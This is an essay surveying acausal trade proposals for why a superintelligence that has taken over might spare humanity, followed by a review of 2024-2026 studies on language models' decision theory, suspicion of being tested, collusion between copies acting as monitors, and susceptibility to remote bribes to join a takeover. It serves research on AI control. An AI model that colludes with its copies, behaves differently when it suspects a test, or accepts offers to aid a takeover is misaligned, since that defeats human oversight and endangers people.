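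Bostrom's new version uses acausal trade. The builders give the AI a porous value, one that covers an enormous region but takes up almost no room in any part of it. For example, the AI might want at least one "cookie", which could be a particular one-megabyte file, in every Hubble volume, a region of space billions of light years across. The AI can make a cookie in its own Hubble volume but can't reach the others. The superintelligences there can make one using almost no resources, and in return they get some influence over what the AI does. They know nothing about the people on Earth, but the AI does, so they can ask it to look after those people.

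The builders can add this value to whatever other goal they try to give the AI. Let U₁ be the AI's utility from that main goal, and let U₂, between 0 and 1, be the share of alien AIs that make a cookie. When U₁ is not negative, the AI maximises

U = U₁(1 + γU₂) + εU₂,

where γ sets the importance of cookies and ε is a tiny number that keeps the AI interested in them if U₁ is zero.

Bostrom supposes that the main goal goes wrong and the AI wants paperclips. It controls 10¹¹ galaxies, γ is 0.1, and no alien would make a cookie without a trade. If a trade leads 1% of the alien AIs to make one, the AI's utility is multiplied by 1 + 0.1 × 0.01, or 1.001. It would give up about a thousandth of its galaxies, or 10⁸, for that. (Bostrom's figure is 10⁹, ten times what his formula gives.) He then supposes that the aliens capture only 1% of this surplus, that 1% of them have any human-friendly values,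 and that those values have 1% of the influence among that group. People would still get 100 galaxies, or 1,000 by his figure.

This assumes that the other aliens are, on balance, indifferent to people. The friendly values have only one ten-thousandth of the aliens' combined influence, so hostile values with a slightly larger share could outweigh them.

The cookie is also hard to design. A superintelligence has to be able to guess what it is, but a civilisation like ours should not be able to, since it would have nothing useful to trade. The guess needn't be exact, because a superintelligence could easily make a septillion different files. Bostrom considered using the human genome, so that only AIs from human-like species would know what to make. In a small universe, no other species would have our DNA. A universe large enough to contain other species with our DNA would also contain AIs that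 wanted nearly every other possible genome, so an alien could make almost any genome and satisfy some AI.

It also matters how the AI counts cookies. If it counts the share of Hubble volumes that contain one, and superintelligences exist in only one volume in 10²⁰⁰, nothing they do will noticeably change that share. If it counts the share of superintelligences that make one, an alien can gain influence by creating copies of itself. Bostrom would count only superintelligences that arose independently, but an alien would then gain by preventing others from arising. And if so many AIs want cookies that aliens make every kind anyway, each AI can enjoy its cookies without giving anything in return. He suggests counting a cookie only if an alien made it specifically to trade with that AI.

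All this has to be in place before the AI takes over. A paperclip maximiser not designed this way has no reason to start wanting cookies. The proposal therefore helps only if builders who failed to give the AI good values managed to give it this simpler one.

### Arguments in place of simulations

Andrew Critch, whose earlier work extended the FairBot result to programs with limited time, argues in *Acausal normalcy* (2023) that distant agents would reason about each other with arguments or proofs rather than simulations. He says arguments and proofs take far less computing power and can refer to each other without an infinite regress. Many accounts of acausal trade instead have each civilisation simulating the other, which leads to the same endless loop as when two programs do it.

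One of his examples is Payor's lemma, a result in logic similar to Löb's theorem. Let x be the statement "both civilisations keep the norm", and let S be the statement "if x is provable, then x". Suppose that both civilisations will keep the norm if S is provable. A short proof then shows that they keep it.

1. If x is true, S is true as well, because S claims only that x holds under a certain condition.
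2. Anyone who has a proof of x can therefore extend it into a proof of S.
3. Both civilisations keep the norm if S is provable. So if x is provable, x is true.
4. The last sentence of step 3 is S, and steps 1 to 3 have just proved it.
5. Since S is provable, both civilisations keep the norm.

This proof requires each civilisation to know that the other has adopted the policy. Neither has to simulate the other, and unlike the proof about FairBot, this one uses no self-referential sentence.

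Critch also thinks that bargaining with one distant partner at a time is inefficient. A civilisation gains more by working out what distant agents generally value and producing that, because many of them will then reward it. Civilisations can also agree on norms and refuse to trade with those that break them. He compares this to moral philosophers asking which rules everyone could accept after reflection.

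He expects norms about boundaries to be among the most widely shared. A boundary, in his sense, is anything that separates a thing from its surroundings, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence or a national border. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. Many kinds of beings have boundaries, so many of them should be able to think of the norm independently. The norm would require aliens to get people's consent before visiting Earth, and distant civilisations to get it before filling this part of the universe with copies of themselves.

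A norm like this would favour leaving Earth alone, but Critch strongly suspects that acausal norms are not compelling enough for AI systems to discover and obey them automatically, and he says they don't solve the problem of AI safety. People also respect each other's boundaries partly because they may get hurt if they don't, and humans would have no such deterrent against an AI that had already taken over.

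Wei Dai asked in the comments why distant civilisations would agree on norms rather than combine their utility functions into one, much as Oesterheld proposed. Critch replied that they would need norms about boundaries even to do that, because they would have to decide how to combine the functions and whether to admit an agent that had exaggerated its preferences to get a larger share. Dai also pointed out that if most civilisations lose control of their AIs, most of the acausal economy may consist of misaligned AIs. This is a bigger problem for the hope that these norms will protect people. Another commenter expected the acausal economy to be aggressively expansionist, since the agents that seize the most resources have the most to trade.

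A third asked why aliens should treat people well when people can contribute so little. Norms protect the weak only if somebody stronger wants them to. One reader also noted that simulators can influence an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT), but an argument that distant agents favour a norm gives it no reason to comply.

### The cosmic host

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) asked what a new superintelligence might owe to those who were there before it. He uses "cosmic host" for the entity or entities whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. These might be galactic civilisations, simulators, superintelligences or gods. He thinks a host probably exists because there are several ways one could, as space may be infinite, there may be many universes, or people may be living in a simulation.

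The host may care about places it doesn't control and could influence them through acausal trade. The AI may also come within the host's reach later, for example if it meets an older civilisation. An AI that cares only about the effects of its acts would then have a reason to prepare for the meeting.

Bostrom suggests that the members may share norms, either because advanced minds come to want similar things or because they coordinate by modelling one another. A newcomer would have a prudential reason to respect those norms if its own interests depended on doing so. He also offers several moral reasons:

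- The norms may be part of what morality is.
- A newcomer may owe its hosts some deference. A traveller who shares a sleeping compartment should leave the window open if everyone else wants it open, even if she is strong enough to close it.
- The host may simply know more than people do about what is right.

A paperclip maximiser would not act on the moral reasons. Bostrom notes that superintelligences can be expected to act on prudential reasons but may need moral motives to act on moral ones. A misaligned AI's behaviour would therefore depend on what reward the host would give for good behaviour, and how likely the host was to give it.

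He concludes that people should try to make any superintelligence they build a "good cosmic citizen", which cooperates with others, respects their preferences and uses only a permitted share of its resources for its own purposes. The host may want people to build a superintelligence, since one could discover and carry out the host's norms much better than people can. If so, the host would dislike delays that made it likely that nobody would ever build one.

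The host might also want people to solve alignment. Human values seem to have sharply diminishing returns, so an AI that shared them would be easy to satisfy and would make a good neighbour. But Bostrom also considers that failed alignment may tend to produce the same goal everywhere. If most members of the host are AIs with that goal, they may prefer that people fail at alignment too.

Bostrom describes no norm that requires an AI to spare its makers, though he says the host might care about the welfare of people it doesn't control.

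A later critique, *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026), sets out the many assumptions the idea requires. Advanced civilisations must be rational in a way we would recognise, be able to coordinate, and have stable preferences about distant places. Those preferences must also give others a reason to comply, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. The essay argues that these assumptions need better support. Civilisations separated by millions of light years can hardly negotiate, and if they think very differently, they may not be able to predict one another either.

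The author also distinguishes norms from domination. A norm lasts because several parties expect one another to comply and can respond if somebody doesn't. A rule is domination if it holds only because a stronger party can impose it and lose almost nothing by doing so. By this definition, an AI that has taken over dominates people, so any norm about how it treats them has to come from someone who can affect the AI.

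The author tentatively suggests a bargain in which humanity helps to create a superintelligence that follows cosmic norms, and the superintelligence preserves humanity in return. The superintelligence would give up very little by doing so, and might value the diversity. This might work for people who deliberately built such an AI, but people who built a paperclip maximiser by mistake would have given the host no such help, and so would have no claim on it.

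### Karma tests

Another argument holds that a strong agent should spare weaker ones because it may itself be at the mercy of a stronger one. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) proposes that people, if they become powerful, should simulate worlds in which some other kind of agent comes to rule. One example is a world of magic ruled by a group of old women who have mastered wizardry. The testers would watch how the rulers treat the weak, then give kind rulers a generous share of resources in the outside world and cruel ones nothing. The testers would not punish anyone harshly, because they might be in a test themselves.

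The testers would also edit the rulers' thinking, so that false mathematics seemed to prove that such a world was natural. The author wants this because an AI might otherwise work out that humans could never have won, and so expect that no human civilisation exists to test or reward it. If an AI can't trust even its own proofs on this point, it can't rule out a test. The author expects it to consider the possibility worth about a billionth of the universe, but not to think a test likely.

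The argument can be put as an inequality. Let s be the probability that a stronger agent is in a position to help the AI. Let d be the amount by which sparing people raises the chance that it does help, B the value of that help to the AI, and c what the AI gives up. Sparing people pays when

s × d × B > c.

B is only what a stronger agent would leave the AI, not everything that agent could take. A stronger agent that follows the same rule would leave the AI only as much as the AI leaves for people. If the AI gives up one planet and gets one planet, B equals c. Since s and d can't exceed 1, an AI with linear values can't come out ahead. The AI gains only if the stronger agent is more generous, perhaps because it is much richer and gives the same share of what it owns. If the stronger agent owns 10,000 times as much, s × d has to exceed one in 10,000 for the AI to gain. If s and d are each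 1%, the AI breaks even. The argument is much stronger for an AI that mainly wants to survive, because a small refuge would give it most of what it wants.

The value of d depends on how the two choices are linked. A simulator that watches the AI and rewards kindness makes the link causal, so even a CDT agent has a reason to be kind if it may be in the test. The post gives two partial explanations of why the simulator would reward kindness: people value justice for its own sake, and the simulator also fears a judge. The second explanation requires a further account of why that judge would run tests. If the strongest agent knows that nobody is above it, it has no such reason to run them. The agents below it then lose their reason in turn, as in Oesterheld's line of givers once they knew their places.

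The link may instead be that the stronger agent reasons like the AI. In that case neither has to observe the other, but the AI has to decide how alike they are. *How counterfactual are logical counterfactuals* asks how much else changes when an agent imagines choosing differently. Perhaps only its exact copies also choose differently, or perhaps every agent with the same decision theory does. The paper criticises the usual examples for dividing the world into exact simulations of the agent and things that are nothing like it. An AI and an unknown alien superintelligence would be somewhere in between, so nobody can say whether d is 0.5 or a billionth.

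An AI that expects to be the strongest agent anywhere therefore has little reason to accept the argument. Under CDT or evidential decision theory (EDT), its only reason is that it might be wrong about being the strongest, and the less it doubts this, the larger the reward it would need. An updateless AI might still spare people if that policy looked good before it knew its own strength, which again depends on how much strong agents have to offer.

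One commenter objected that a few people running strange tests wouldn't show that such tests are common, and that a civilisation with no alignment problem has no reason to run them. The author replied that any group that fears losing a conflict completely might run them. The commenter also doubted that anyone could fool every part of a superintelligence's mind. The author answered that the rulers under test needn't be superintelligent, and that the testers could rewind any mind that noticed something wrong.

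The hardest question for the proposal, raised by David Matolcsi, is how the AI would know whom to spare. The simulators might care about humans, octopuses or rocks, and an AI that doubts logic itself can't assume that they care about "agents". The proposal's author suggested being kind to all weaker agents, since about 10²² stars leave plenty of room. Matolcsi replied that there isn't enough room if one defines "agent" and "existing" broadly enough. He prefers to start with trades between nearby branches, where humans and AIs have some idea of what the others want, and gradually include stranger partners. He still thinks such trades are eventually worth trying, but sees a decent chance that they won't work at all.

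### Selling brain scans to aliens

Nate Soares thinks people who hope for help from aliens should imagine a simpler possibility, that an AI that kills everyone might first scan their brains and keep the scans in case it later meets a civilisation that would like to buy them. Kind aliens might pay for the scans in paperclips and give the people in them somewhere to live.

This is ordinary trade, in which the two sides meet and the aliens give the AI matter or energy in exchange for the scans. The AI needs no unusual decision theory and doesn't have to consider whether it is in a simulation. It only has to expect that someone will offer enough for the scans. Soares prefers to discuss this case because a distant partner in an acausal trade would have to be as kind as these aliens and would also have to predict the AI correctly.

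Selling scanned minds gives the AI a reason to preserve the minds but not Earth. Once it has the scans, it can use the planet and everyone's bodies for something else. Unlike a living planet, an archive of scans is small enough to take anywhere, and the AI can wait millions of years for a buyer. Keeping Earth habitable could also delay the AI when time matters most to it. By Greenblatt's and Ord's figures, a month's delay would lose it about 17 times as much as scanning everyone and running the copies. Aliens could in principle offer more for a living Earth, but the AI would have to expect that offer before it destroyed the planet.

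The AI might not scan everyone. If buyers mainly want to know what humans were like, a few thousand scans may be enough. Soares describes being scanned and sold as people getting themselves killed and then relying on the competence and compassion of aliens. The people scanned could not choose their buyer, and the highest bidder may not be kind.

### What else outsiders might want

The simplest possibility is that outsiders don't care. *What can we say about the cosmic host* gives several reasons why advanced civilisations might leave others alone. They might hide for fear of attack, lose interest in the rest of the universe, or avoid contact because it would make other civilisations too much like themselves. Or they might switch most of their computers off for billions of years, until a colder universe lets them compute more efficiently. A dormant civilisation would mainly want to keep others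 away from its resources, and would have no opinion about Earth. Indifferent outsiders make help less likely, but like simulators who ignore the AI's choice, they give the AI no reason to do harm.

Some outsiders might want the matter itself. The alien in Bostrom's earlier Hail Mary proposal might ask for a program that served only the alien's goals, and a host made up of resource-hungry AIs might want every available planet. As with the competing bids from other branches, this threatens Earth only if such outsiders want Earth in particular or have already claimed the other planets. But an AI that had promised to use everything in its reach for a distant partner's project would have to use Earth too.

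Outsiders who want something done to people are a more direct danger, because the AI can't satisfy them by using Mars instead of Earth. *What can we say about the cosmic host* considers a civilisation so convinced of its own morality that it sees imposing that morality on others as generous, and compares it to European colonisers who set out to "improve" indigenous peoples. An AI acting for such a civilisation might keep everyone alive but change what they want and believe.

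The same essay suggests some norms that cooperative civilisations might share: give some weight to every being that matters morally, avoid irreversible losses, and prioritise preventing extreme suffering over adding mild pleasure. The first two favour sparing humanity, but the last could favour altering people so that they no longer suffer severely, or even killing them if the outsiders thought no gentler change would work.

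There may also be outsiders who enjoy cruelty. According to the karma-test post, they are rare because evolution tends to favour similar values in different species. Matolcsi replied that this gives no assurance about beings from worlds with a different logic, who may not have evolved at all. A cruel buyer could be worse for people than an AI that killed them.

Outsiders who would like to change people might still choose not to. Bostrom imagines parents who want their child to take over the family farm and could legally inject a serum to guarantee it. They might decline out of respect for the child's freedom. Critch's norm of consent would also rule out the serum. An AI that wants to trade with outsiders would have to guess how many would respect people's freedom in this way, how many would rather change people, and what each group would offer.

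## Whether the AI systems being built would reason this way, 2024 to 2026

All of these bargains depend on how the AI reasons. AI companies' most capable current systems are language models, which learn from a huge amount of human writing and then from rewards for good answers. Researchers can ask these models what they would do in Newcomb's problem, have them play games against copies of themselves, and look for signs that they suspect they are being tested.

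### What language models answer

In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and several colleagues released a set of questions, now called DTBench, about Newcomb-like problems, where an agent's decision is evidence about what similar agents do. According to Epoch AI's description, *DTBench*, the benchmark has 537 multiple-choice questions, most written by Oesterheld. Of these, 407 have a correct answer, such as what causal decision theory (CDT) recommends in a given case, and random guessing gets 40% of them right. The other 130 ask what the model itself favours. Researchers usually report how often those answers match evidential decision theory (EDT).

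The best models now make almost no mistakes on the factual questions. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answers 98% of the 407 questions correctly. Emery Cooper, another specialist, had independently checked every question.

The 2024 study found that models that understood the theories better were also more likely to side with EDT. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, reports the same pattern among recent Claude models. When Anthropic let a model think for longer, both its understanding and its agreement with EDT went up.

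A University of Latvia thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, found a similar preference on a different set of problems, in which an algorithm varied the themes and payoffs. Fifteen models answered each of 64 problems six times, giving 5,760 responses. On average, 84% of a model's responses supported EDT's answer.

Informal tests have produced similar results. In *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* (2025), jacktlab found that every model he tried would take only the opaque box. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports the same result for seven models in early 2026, but each model was asked only a few questions, and the wording may have influenced the answers.

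A second version of that test reduced the million-dollar prize to $1,001. One box is then the better choice only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time, by the formula ½ + K/(2M). Two models, DeepSeek and Kimi, switched to taking both boxes. DeepSeek assumed 99% accuracy, which makes one box worth about $990 and two boxes about $1,010. Grok got the same figures and still took one box. The author considered Grok more principled than DeepSeek. But taking both boxes is the better choice at that accuracy under CDT, EDT and logical decision theory (LDT), so Grok may have learned that one box is the right answer without learning why.

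The seven models also agreed about Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle that bears on how an AI would count its copies. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and erase her memory of the first waking before the second. "Thirders" think she should give heads a probability of one third when she wakes, since only one of the three possible wakings follows heads. "Halfers" think it should still be one half. The thirders' method resembles weighing each possible future by the number of copies in it, which gave Rolf Nelson's rogue AI an 84% chance of being in a simulation. The halfers' method is closer to the one that gave the AI a 5% chance.

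All seven models were thirders. But the author could sometimes persuade Claude to adopt a version of the halfer view, with 55% confidence, by showing it a series of posts defending that view and walking it through the reasoning. If a few blog posts can change how a model counts copies, its first answer is weak evidence of what it would conclude after years of thought.

### EDT or LDT

The difference between EDT and LDT affects which partners an AI would accept in acausal trade, but most DTBench questions have the same answer under both. Anthropic therefore looked at 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 had worked out what functional decision theory (FDT) or a similar theory would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that FDT agreed with EDT, and it always chose their shared answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT against EDT, and it chose FDT's answer ten times.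 Anthropic suggests that the model may lean towards FDT rather than EDT. No expert had checked what FDT recommends in each case, so these counts rely on the model's reading of the theory.

Mythos 5 refused to pay in one of the 12 cases, a puzzle called XOR blackmail. A company may have a scandal coming that would cost it $150 million. A perfect predictor sends it a letter asking for $100 million in exactly two situations: there is no scandal and the company will pay, or there is a scandal and it won't. Once the letter arrives, paying would mean that there was no scandal, so EDT recommends paying, even though paying does nothing to prevent a scandal. If the chance of a scandal is 1%, a company with a policy of paying expects to lose 0.99 × $100 million + 0.01 × $150 million, or $100.5 million, while a company that refuses expects to lose only $1.5 million.

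An AI that reasoned like the paying company would be easy to exploit, so it matters whether a model that favours EDT would still refuse to pay in this case. The transcript is weak evidence that it would, because Mythos 5 recognised the puzzle from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper and noted that the expected answer was to refuse. Anthropic acknowledges that the model's awareness of being tested may have influenced its choice.

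Cooper found a less clear pattern in an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7. In a comment on the post *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Cooper set aside questions whose answers might not reveal a preference between the theories. One of these asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her training method will produce an agent that behaves as CDT recommends. Opus 4.7 said no all four times. That counts as the CDT answer, but the model may only have meant that the assistant has no such duty. Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT on 17 of the remaining questions. EDT and FDT give the same answer to 13 of those, so a preference for FDT can't explain those disagreements.

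It is also unclear why models favour one box when most decision theorists favour two. They may have converged on the truth, as some LDT supporters hope. But their training data also includes a great deal of online writing by people who reject CDT, and jacktlab points out that AI companies may be copying one another. Agreement among seven models therefore doesn't count as seven independent pieces of evidence. He also warns that a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

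### Games against copies

Anthropic tests models on decision theory partly because companies may use one copy of a model to monitor another. Models that lean towards evidential decision theory (EDT) might cooperate with their copies without communicating, which would make them less reliable monitors. Leaning towards EDT might also make it easier for other agents to cooperate with these models.

Training could instead push models toward causal decision theory (CDT). Anthropic cites researcher Alex Mallen's argument that reinforcement learning (RL), which strengthens behaviour that earns reward, may favour CDT because it often selects actions that *cause* high reward. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes an experiment that produced this effect in Kimi K2.6, a language model developed in China.

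The researchers had Kimi play prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Cooperating takes 1 point from the player and gives 2 to the copy, so each gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. For each of 32 versions of the game, they sampled 16 answers at a time and graded each by its average score against the other 15. They then trained Kimi to make answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

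If eight of the 16 answers cooperate, a cooperating answer meets seven cooperators and eight defectors and averages (7 − 8)/15, or about −0.07 points. A defecting answer meets eight cooperators and seven defectors and averages 16/15, or about 1.07. Training therefore strengthens defection, even though the answers would average 1 point if all cooperated and 0 if all defected. The grading treats the other answers as fixed, as CDT does.

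Before training had much effect, Kimi's reasoning could lead it to either cooperate or defect. In one version of the dilemma, it played one of two shop owners deciding whether to hold or cut prices. It first worked out that cutting was better whatever the other owner did, then cited Hofstadter's superrationality and decided to hold.

After 70 rounds of training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory, based on 1,000 samples. Asked whether it was irrational to cooperate with a twin, it said yes 18 times out of 20, up from none. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from EDT to CDT and two moved the other way, a net loss of about a third of the answers that had matched only EDT.

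The researchers made the effect as easy as possible to observe, and they doubt that companies will train models on games so similar to the one in the experiment. Ordinary training with several AIs may push models towards causal decision theory much more weakly, but there may also be far more of such training. The experiment shows that a company could unintentionally change its model's decision theory, and with it the model's openness to acausal trade.

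### Suspecting a test

Language models often suspect that they are being tested. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, Mythos 5 found that a prescription for ten times the normal dose of a blood thinner was about to go out with no pharmacist on duty. It called the situation "a classic agentic safety test", considered what the correct behaviour for the test was, and decided to alert someone but not intervene.

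Models' suspicions that they are being tested don't always appear in their output, so Anthropic also looked for them in three other ways. It compared the model's internal activity with the patterns that appear when a prompt mentions testing. It used a second system to translate the internal activity at 300 points in each transcript into short descriptions. It also asked the model afterwards how likely the conversation was to be an artificial evaluation rather than real use.

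All three methods found high rates of suspicion in Anthropic's automated tests. The rates were lowest in scenarios taken from real coding sessions and higher in strange ones, such as when the model found a note from an earlier copy explaining how to escape. But the methods often gave different results for the same transcript, and the follow-up question may have prompted some of the suspicion.

Anthropic saw no dramatic increase in such suspicions in Mythos 5 compared with earlier models, but reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced them significantly more often than its predecessors. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, notes that Anthropic also found more voiced suspicion in that model than in some recent ones, while data from Petri, an auditing tool, suggested the opposite. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic's methods underestimate the problem.

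The fact that these models suspect they are being tested does not show that they would also take Matolcsi's simulators seriously. A model that suspects a laboratory test thinks that an AI company in its own world has written a fake conversation. It has good reason to, because companies do this routinely and the fakes often contain mistakes. Someone who believes in a distant simulator thinks that the company, the users and the planet are all part of a simulation. That belief has to rest on an argument about what advanced civilisations do, because no clumsy detail would give the simulation away.

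Anthropic's follow-up question can't detect this belief, because it contrasts an artificial evaluation with real use. A model that thought its whole world was a simulation could still classify a conversation with someone in it as real use. A model that becomes less suspicious as a scenario becomes more realistic might not be suspicious at all in a perfect simulation.

The expected reward also differs. A model that suspects it is in a laboratory test may try to do what its developers want, and they don't want it to take over. But an AI that has already taken over can rule out most such tests, and would have to work out what a far more powerful simulator wants.

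The laboratory findings are somewhat relevant because they show that models readily consider that a situation may not be what it seems. Anthropic also suggests that some real situations could be strange enough to make a model suspect a test, and taking over the world might well be one of them. But suspicion doesn't always change what a model does. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with testing, the model's behaviour generally changed only slightly.

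Developers also have a reason to remove this suspicion, since it makes their tests less informative. If they succeeded by training a model to assume its situation is always real, they might produce the axiom Nelson worried about, and no simulator could influence the resulting AI.

### Payments promised from far away

An AI that learned to pursue reward might care about the reward itself rather than paperclips. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* places such AIs in a wider class that wants its behaviour to be retained and used, or wants something closely tied to that, such as a high score. It contrasts this class with schemers, which want influence in order to achieve some further goal.

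Fitness-seeking AIs may be easy to satisfy, and therefore easy to bribe. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that they might respond to remote incentives, offered by someone without access to the company that runs them. Whether they would respond depends on which rewards they care about.

Suppose a company can give an AI at most 1 unit of reward for a task, and someone promises it a million units later for doing something else. If the AI values every unit equally, regardless of when or where it gets it, it should accept if it thinks the chance of getting the million units is above one in a million. An AI that cares only about its score on the present task would ignore the promise, unless it thought it might be in a simulation where the person making the promise controls that score. Suppose the company controls the score in reality, the simulator controls it in the simulation,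 and 1 unit is at stake in each. The AI would then obey the simulator only if it thought it was more likely than not to be in a simulation.

That threshold is lower after a takeover, because the AI would control its own score in the real world and risk very little of it by sparing people. In both cases the AI must also believe that whoever made the promise will learn what it did and keep the promise.

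This argument doesn't require the actors offering reward to be friendly. An AI that wants reward doesn't care what the reward is for, and Redwood Research expects that other misaligned AIs, or people trying to seize power, could easily influence it. If friendly actors have a measure of 0.1 and hostile ones 0.9, and each offers the same reward, the hostile offers are worth nine times as much to an AI that weighs them by measure. Hostile actors might be less willing to provide reward, but keeping a reward signal high takes so few resources that they may do it anyway.

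The timing also favours hostile offers. Matolcsi's offer applies only to an AI that has already taken over, while a hostile offer could reward an AI for helping with the takeover itself. An AI that responds to distant incentives might therefore treat people better after a takeover but also be more likely to take part in one. A company that trained its models to ignore all such offers would reduce that risk but lose whatever protection the friendly offers provide.

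### An AI that revises its own decision theory

The AI that decides what to do with Earth may reason very differently from the models researchers can test now. Redwood Research suggests this could begin if an AI that learned to seek reward finds that the goal makes little sense after training and starts to reflect on what it wants, with unpredictable results. A superintelligence could go further and rewrite how it makes decisions.

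How an AI would choose to rewrite itself depends partly on the decision theory it starts with. A CDT agent would rewrite itself to pay in counterfactual mugging if it could do so before the coin toss. But it gains nothing by becoming one that trades with civilisations beyond its reach, because no change it makes can affect what they do. An EDT agent may see its own rewriting as evidence that similar agents elsewhere are doing the same, so it could have a reason to become such a trader. An AI that considers only what rewriting itself would cause could therefore keep whatever attitude to distant civilisations its training happened to give it.

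It also matters how much the AI knows when it first considers the question. A language model has read much of what people have written about physics, AI and humanity's prospects before it makes any decision. If it treats all of that as settled fact, it may already be in the position of the agent who has seen the coin land tails, and it would have no selfish reason to become updateless about what it has read.

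An argument could also persuade an AI to change its mind. Cooper and colleagues test how well models handle arguments by asking them to rate some from philosophy and AI safety and checking how consistent their beliefs are. They combine the results with the DTBench score into a single index, on which the best model in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 against an estimated maximum of about 91. So models that can say almost perfectly what each decision theory recommends are still noticeably worse at judging arguments. The trend towards EDT among more capable models might continue as they improve, or it might reverse when they understand the arguments better than the people who wrote them.

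### Dismissing the simulation argument

A very capable AI might consider all of this and decide that the chance of being in a simulation isn't worth acting on. Like Soares, it might expect its simulated copies to matter little, perhaps because it gives more weight to worlds that follow simple physical laws than to simulations run inside them, however many there are. Matolcsi thinks this view underestimates how naturally a young AI would think of humanity's descendants as possible simulators.

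An AI that gave simulations little weight could still be persuaded by a large enough offer. But if it ignored very small probabilities altogether, no offer would be large enough, and the simulators couldn't find an argument that worked without first knowing how the AI reasons.
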